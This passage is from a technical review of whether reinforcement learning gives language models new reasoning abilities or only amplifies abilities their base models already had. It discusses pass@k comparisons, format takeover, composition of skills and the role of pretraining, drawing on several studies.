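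*Inherited, Not Invented* measures how much reasoning traces in the training data change a model's writing. Olmo 3 wrote "wait" at most 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens during pretraining and 4.03 times after mid-training. Two other base models whose training data included reasoning traces, MiMo-7B and SmolLM3-3B, wrote it 4.95 and 4.18 times. By this measure, these base models already sounded like the finished reasoning model QwQ-32B, which wrote it 4.42 times. Zero RL raised MiMo's rate further, to 6.62. The older OLMo-2 7B wrote the word only 0.16 times per 1,000 tokens, and the models trained from it never used the word.

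The evidence from Olmo 3 shows that RL on this base model mostly brought out a style that was already there. It doesn't show that pretraining on human text alone would have produced that style, or that RL couldn't have created it in the models that wrote the traces in Olmo 3's training data.

Older base models are more useful for that question. OLMo-2 rarely wrote "wait", but in Essential AI's tests it often corrected a planted mistake when the researchers supplied the word. So it had some ability to fix errors but not the habit of stopping to look for them. Outsiders can't trace where Qwen3's "Alright" came from because Alibaba's pretraining data is private.

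## Can reinforcement learning produce reasoning the base model lacked?

RL changes few of a model's choices, but those changes can determine whether it solves a problem. Several groups have therefore tested whether RL-trained models solve problems that their base models can't. On standard maths tests, a base model usually matches its RL-trained version when it gets hundreds of tries per problem. But RL can make a model much better at tasks that pretraining barely covered, well beyond what its starting model achieves in a thousand tries, as long as the model sometimes succeeds during training.

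### What pass@k measures

A model that solves a problem with probability p on each try will solve it at least once in k tries with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Pass@k is the average of this probability over all the problems in a test. In the invented example below, the test has two problems, and RL has made the model much better at one and hopeless at the other.

| | Base model | RL-trained model |
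|---|---|---|
| Solves problem A on one try | 20% | 90% |
| Solves problem B on one try | 2% | 0% |
| pass@1 | 11% | 45% |
| pass@8 | 49% | 50% |
| pass@9 | 52% | 50% |
| pass@128 | 96% | 50% |

RL has quadrupled the model's single-try accuracy, but the base model solves more problems once each model gets nine tries per problem. This can only happen if the base model has a higher success rate per try than the RL-trained model on at least one problem.

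A base model can overtake its RL-trained version in pass@k at large k even if RL taught the model to solve new problems. This would happen if the model learned to solve three new problems but lost the ability to solve five old ones, so researchers need to compare which problems each model solves.

Some of the right answers may also be lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 tries.

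Sampling can't prove that a base model is unable to solve a problem. If 1,024 tries all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.3%. And since a language model gives every string some probability, any base model would match the RL-trained model given enough tries. The comparison is therefore only informative at a number of tries that is practical to run.

### Base models that catch up

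The best-known evidence for amplification comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared base models with their RL-trained versions on six maths tests, with the same prompt and a limit of 16,384 tokens per answer. Most of the RL-trained models were the Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1-8B models from SimpleRL-Zoo.

The RL-trained models were ahead at k = 1, but the base models overtook them on every test once k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of university-level problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. Two models that other teams had trained to score well on AIME 2024 started almost 30 points ahead on that test but also fell behind as k grew.

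The base model also solved nearly all of the AIME 2024 problems that the RL-trained model solved. This is stronger evidence than the crossing, because it suggests that RL training led to few newly solved problems, which the averages alone can't show.

Yue and colleagues also ran RL themselves. Accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, but coverage, measured by pass@256, fell. Switching between six RL algorithms made little difference. Sampling 32 answers per question instead of 8 helped slightly, but the base model still scored higher at large k. By contrast, fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B on answers from DeepSeek-R1 raised its pass@k above the base model's at every k. They conclude that imitation can add reasoning patterns but current RL can't.

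To check for lucky guesses, they read the reasoning behind right answers to GSM8K questions that a model solved less than 5% of the time. The base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such questions, and to 5 of 6 on AIME 2024, excluding an ambiguous case. Those are small samples, but the RL-trained model did no better on either. Programming tests, which are very hard to pass by guessing, showed the same crossings, although the models there had already been fine-tuned.

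Their claim that the RL-trained model's answers "already exist" in the base model's distribution has weaker support. They used the Qwen2.5-7B base model to compute the perplexity of answers from its RL-trained version. Perplexity measures how surprising the average token is, and these answers were among the less surprising ones.

This test covered only two problems, and averaging over tokens hides rare but decisive choices. Suppose a 1,000-token answer depends on ten tokens that the base model would each choose 1% of the time. It would choose all ten only once in 10^20 attempts, so in practice it would never write that answer. Yet perplexity would be only about 5% higher than if the model were certain of those ten tokens. The token-replacement experiment showed that RL appears to work largely through sparse choices of this kind, so low perplexity doesn't mean that the base model could realistically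 have produced the answer.

### One format takes over

Qwen's and Llama's pretraining data is private, so Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues pretrained their own models on open maths data for *Echo Chamber* (2025). The models had 150 million and 1 billion parameters. The data included three collections of solved problems. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 contain solutions written as code, in different styles, and OpenMathInstruct2 contains solutions in prose, so the researchers could tell which collection each of a model's answers resembled.

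They then ran RL on GSM8K problems. Within the first pass through the problems, the 150-million-parameter model switched almost entirely to the TinyGSM format, and its accuracy rose most sharply at the same time. By the end, pass@64 had fallen slightly. With a stronger penalty for drifting from the base model, the model kept some prose answers and pass@64 held steady, with little loss in accuracy.

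RL can make a base model's less common answer format dominant, but it can also amplify a less accurate one. One base model used the OpenMathInstruct1 format in 62% of its answers and the TinyGSM format in 28%, but RL made TinyGSM dominant because those answers were more accurate. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the initial shares were similar and TinyGSM answers were still more accurate, yet RL made OpenMathInstruct1 dominant and accuracy dropped.

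The larger model settled on prose, even though it rarely wrote prose at first and was more accurate in the TinyGSM format. The worked example of a rare habit can't explain this, because a rare and less accurate format would lose if success rates stayed fixed, as they do in that example. Prose answers probably improved faster during training, since Zhao and colleagues suggest the larger model had more capacity to solve problems in words.

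A switch between code and prose can make answers longer or shorter without changing how much the model checks its work. The two models were trained on the same data with similar RL, so a difference in length between them could be due to format.

Some of the gains went beyond format. After RL on GSM8K alone, one of the 1-billion-parameter models rose from 33.4% to 43.6% on the harder MATH-500. On recent AIME problems, accuracy barely changed but pass@64 improved, which is the reverse of what Yue and colleagues found. More lucky guesses could explain part of the pass@64 gain.

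### A base model that didn't catch up

Mistral-Small-24B is the main counterexample on standard maths tests. Zeng and colleagues found that RL training raised its pass@k on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 by 13 to 30 points at every k they tried, up to 128. The trained model's pass@1 also overtook the base model's pass@8, and the gap between its own pass@1 and pass@8 widened during training. That gap should have narrowed if RL had only made the model's best answers more frequent.

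The two tests have only 70 problems in total, so a 13-point lead is about nine problems. Yue and colleagues found that some base models overtook their RL-trained versions only at hundreds of tries, so the Mistral base model might still catch up beyond 128. Qwen's chat template may also have hurt the Mistral base model's performance. Rerunning the tests with a plainer prompt and 1,024 tries would be an easy way to find out.

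Qwen2.5-32B had the same training as Mistral, but RL hardly changed how often it checked its work, and Yue and colleagues found that its base model caught up with enough tries. Mistral came to check its work far more often, and its base model hadn't caught up by 128 tries. We would expect this if learning to check had let Mistral solve new problems. But the evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from two models that different teams tested on partly different problems.

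### Learning to combine known skills

The clearest evidence that reinforcement learning can create new reasoning comes from artificial tasks. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, wrote 25 functions that alter a string, for instance by removing its vowels or doubling every character, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on correct predictions for single functions until it had learned what each one did. The fine-tuning data included no examples of applying one function to the output of another.

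They then ran RL on two-function problems, hiding the function definitions and rewarding only the right final string. They tested the model on combinations of functions it hadn't seen during RL. Accuracy on three-function problems rose from 5% to about 30%, and on four-function problems from 1% to 15%. RL on single functions left both accuracies near zero.

Rejection fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate its own correct answers, did much worse than RL when trained on the same two-function problems. It reached only 15% on new two-function combinations and never passed 2.6% on three functions, while RL reached 64% and 27%. Rejection fine-tuning is close to the simplified training behind Models A and B, so the simple arithmetic for those models must leave out something that RL does. The comparison doesn't identify what that is, because the two methods also used different learning rates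 and RL generated fresh answers much more often.

On one- and two-function problems, the starting model closed the gap with the RL-trained model as k grew, as in Yue and colleagues' experiments. On five-function problems, the RL-trained model's lead widened from 4 points at k = 1 to about 25 at k = 1,024. Yuan and colleagues argue that earlier studies found no new skills because they tested models on problems the base model could already solve.

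The types of errors also changed. On three-function problems, more than half of the starting model's answers ignored that the functions were nested. After RL, none did, and the most common error was applying a single function incorrectly.

The starting model could already solve many two-function problems given enough tries, so RL had successes to reward. The new ability was extending this to three, four or five functions. Fine-tuning may also have suppressed an ability Llama already had. Nested function calls are common in computer code, and about 116,000 single-function examples might have taught the model to stop after one. In that case, RL was partly restoring the earlier ability.

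Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided that uncertainty by pretraining a transformer from scratch on chains of simple symbol replacements. They knew everything in the training data and could check every step the model wrote. The conference version, *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, reports that the RL-trained model solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more samples. Rejection fine-tuning helped early and then levelled off, much as it did for Yuan and colleagues.

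Other studies disagree about what the model needs to practise. In *OMEGA* (2025), RL on separate maths skills often raised accuracy on those skills above 69%, but the models could rarely combine them. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the lack of combined problems in training. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) supports their explanation, reporting that practice on combined tasks carries over to individual skills much better than practice on individual skills carries over to combined tasks.

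*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) is an exception. After RL on single programming skills, the model solved 60–70% of some unseen combinations of those skills, up from near zero. The suggested reason is that a program can often combine two skills by joining two pieces of code, whereas a maths problem may need a new idea. In both *OMEGA* and *RL Grokking Recipe*, accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that needed a qualitatively different method.

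*Select and Improve* (2026) seems to contradict Yuan and colleagues. RL on chains of three to five algebra problems did not help a model that knew the individual steps, unless fine-tuning had included some two-part chains. The results may differ because Yuan and colleagues started RL on two-function problems, which their model sometimes solved, while three-part chains may have been too hard for a model that had never seen a chain. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) also finds, like Yuan and colleagues, that the individual skills must come first. In its hardest test, a 1-billion-parameter Llama scored 36.9% after learning the separate skills and then combining them through RL, but 10.5% after fine-tuning on combined examples.

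The effect extends to more ordinary maths. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of problems so that solving the second required the answer to the first. After RL on these pairs, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 69.4% on chains of three problems, compared with 40.3% after RL on single problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 78.4% and 58.5%.

### Starting before pretraining is finished

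If RL can only bring out what pretraining has put in, it should do little for a model that has barely begun pretraining. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) tested this in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them mathematics, and applied RL to checkpoints saved along the way.

After 4 billion tokens, RL already raised accuracy on GSM8K from about 2% to 18%. It also raised pass@32, so it did more than increase the frequency of solutions the base model could already find within 32 tries. The base model had eight worked examples in its prompt and the RL-trained model had none, so the comparison, if anything, favored the base model.

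The pattern changed when Bansal and colleagues fine-tuned the model on worked solutions before RL. Fine-tuning raised pass@32, and RL then raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. They conclude that the narrowing reported by Yue and colleagues arises only when RL follows fine-tuning.

That explanation doesn't fit easily, because Yue and colleagues applied no fine-tuning before RL in their main maths comparisons and still saw the narrowing. Qwen's pretraining may have acted like fine-tuning, as Liu and colleagues suspected, but the Llama base model caught up too. A simpler possibility is that 32 tries, the most Bansal and colleagues used, are too few, since many of the crossings Yue and colleagues found took more than that.

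The early success was also unreliable. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some runs failed to improve, and the reported scores come from runs that did. On the harder MATH problems, RL worked less well than fine-tuning. The pretraining data still limited what RL could do. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text increased the gain from RL considerably, whereas a model four times as large started higher but gained no more.

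### What the base model needs first

Some researchers think both sides are right about different problems. Zhang and colleagues generated arithmetic word problems that each took a set number of steps. They pretrained a 100-million-parameter model from scratch on problems with 2 to 10 steps, then ran RL on problems of various lengths. An answer counted as correct only if every step was right, which ruled out lucky guesses.

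On problems with 2 to 10 steps, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128, the pattern Yue and colleagues report. RL on problems with 11 to 14 steps, which the base model could occasionally solve, raised pass@128 by up to 42% on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20 steps. Training problems that were too easy or too hard didn't give the same benefit. RL therefore expanded the range of problems the model could solve when the training problems were just beyond what it could reliably do.

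The finding that RL could build on 1% exposure but not on 0.1% comes from another of their tests. In pretraining, the model saw problems of up to 20 steps in one setting but only two-step problems in another. When the second setting made up 1% of the data, RL transferred the longer reasoning to it, even on 20-step problems. But this 1% is a share of the training text and doesn't measure how often a model must already reflect for RL to build on it.

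With the same total computation, mid-training followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8% on problems with 15 to 20 steps. Part of this advantage may come from the worked solutions in mid-training, since the RL-only runs used only final answers. Using most of the computation for mid-training worked best on problems with 11 to 14 steps, but the longest problems needed more RL.

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) tries to turn such findings into a prediction. She measures how often the base model produces a complete, correct solution (full-solution support) and how well it performs each required step on its own (primitive coverage). Coverage is the model's score on its weakest step, since failing one step is enough to spoil a solution.

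If the base model can do the individual steps and often completes solutions, RL should mainly amplify reasoning it already has. If it can do the steps but almost never completes a solution, it has trouble combining them, and RL may or may not begin to improve it. If it can't do some of the steps, it probably needs more supervised training before RL.

Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. F rotates the string, and G adds 3 to the first digit. She gave three small models different kinds of practice, then trained them all with identical RL. The table shows pass@64 on new combinations before and after RL.

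| Practice before RL | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 300 combinations | 3% → 38% | 9% → 55% | 2% → 24% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 50% |
| F and G, then 100 combinations | 18% → 48% | 7% → 32% | 63% → 99% |
| F and G, then 300 combinations | 89% → 100% | 53% → 97% | 99% → 100% |

The two Qwen models could do both operations almost perfectly, but they learned nothing from RL because they never produced a full solution that could be rewarded. A hundred examples of the operations combined were enough for RL to start working.

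Gemma looks like an exception, but according to its training logs, before RL it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 tries. That could be as few as six right answers in 128,000. At that rate, the 9,600 answers in the test would probably include no correct ones. So a model can score zero on a test even when its success rate is high enough for RL to use.

The results support the importance of complete solutions much better than they support the importance of primitive coverage. Models that had practised F and 300 combinations scored close to zero on G alone, yet RL improved them. Qu acknowledges that primitive coverage hasn't yet been shown to predict anything beyond what full-solution support predicts.

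### From solved problems to longer answers

Most of these studies count solved problems and don't measure reflection. A base model that matches its RL-trained version at large k might do so with short, direct answers, while the RL-trained version writes long ones full of checking. RL could also teach a model to solve new problems without making it reflect more. In the word problems of Zhang and colleagues, for example, a 20-step solution is longer than a 10-step one because there is more to calculate, and the worked solutions reach the answer without reflection.

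In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) show why length and new combinations need separate measurements. They sorted Countdown solutions by the structure of their arithmetic. After RL, models could handle more numbers and unfamiliar structures, but they learned shallow, balanced structures before deep, lopsided ones, so difficulty depended on a solution's structure as well as its size.

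Yue and colleagues offer the most direct evidence on long reasoning. They took 2,048 samples for the hardest AIME 2024 problems and printed two of the base model's correct answers, both long and reflective. The base model could therefore reason this way before RL, but two hand-picked examples don't show how often it did. If it did so in one answer in 2,048, only about 0.4% of groups of eight answers would contain such reasoning.

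Long answers also make it hard to distinguish amplifying a reasoning ability from creating one. Suppose a solution takes 60 steps, and any bad step ruins it. A base model that chooses a good step 80% of the time would need about 650,000 tries on average. If RL raises that to 95%, the model succeeds in about 5% of its tries, and its chance of succeeding at least once in 128 tries (pass@128) rises from 0.02% to 99.8%. RL has improved each step only modestly, but the model now solves a problem that its base model would practically never solve.

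Reflection could have the same effect. If the base model learned to catch and repair half of its bad steps, its accuracy per step would in effect rise from 80% to 90%, and its chance of finishing the 60-step solution would rise more than a thousandfold. Even if the model already checked its steps sometimes and RL only made it do so more often, it would still solve new problems. Real steps aren't independent or equally hard, so the numbers are only illustrative.

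The composition experiments suggest that reflection could also grow by RL combining skills the base model already has. To recover from a mistake, a model has to test a result, recognise that it is wrong, return to an earlier point and try something else. A base model may do each of these when prompted, much as OLMo-2 corrected planted errors, but seldom do them all in sequence. Qu's results imply that RL would then need at least a few complete recoveries to reward, which would also explain why the examples Gandhi and colleagues gave Llama made such a difference.

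Nobody has directly tested whether RL can assemble reflection from its parts, because the tasks in the composition experiments never require a model to go back to an earlier step. Researchers could test this by pretraining a small model on some texts with examples of checking results and others with examples of changing approach, but none with both. If the model then learned through RL to check a result, find an error and change approach, that would show RL can combine the parts.
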